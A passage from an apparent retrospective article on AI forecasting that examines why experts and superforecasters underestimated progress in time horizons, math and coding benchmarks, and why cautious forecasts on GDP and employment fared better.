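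Todd describes the same difficulty more generally. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster rate would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible way to account for both possibilities, but the forecasts would be too low if the faster trend continued. He also underestimated the chance that progress would speed up again.

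The time-horizon forecasts show that many panelists expected the recent trend to weaken. If the 80% horizon doubled every three and a half months from April to December 2026, as the 50% horizon had in 2025, it would grow from 1.5 hours to about 7 hours (1.5 × 2^(8 ÷ 3.5)), twice the median forecast. For LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert expected the slowdown to come later, with the best score doubling by the end of 2026 and then little more than doubling again over the next four years.

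Outdated figures made this worse. AI Digest's revenue figure was months old, and LEAP's figure for AI at work was probably half the true one. When a quantity doubles every few months, starting from a figure six months old can halve a forecast even if the growth rate is right.

People also misjudged which tasks would be easy for AI. Todd thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. A mathematician on LEAP's panel had argued much the same. Redwood Research's forecaster made a related mistake about software, expecting AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's usual tasks, and later estimated that it was about 20 times longer. A computer can check a Lean proof or test whether a program works, so a model can try many approaches and discard the failures.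 This probably explains why mathematics and coding produced the largest errors, and why Naam finds much weaker results on messy everyday work tasks.

Cautious forecasts did better on the economy. Todd had agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and in October 2026 he judged that it had not. Superforecasters tend to start from how things usually go, which worked badly for test scores that rose from 24% to 94% in under two years but well for national statistics that seldom change quickly.
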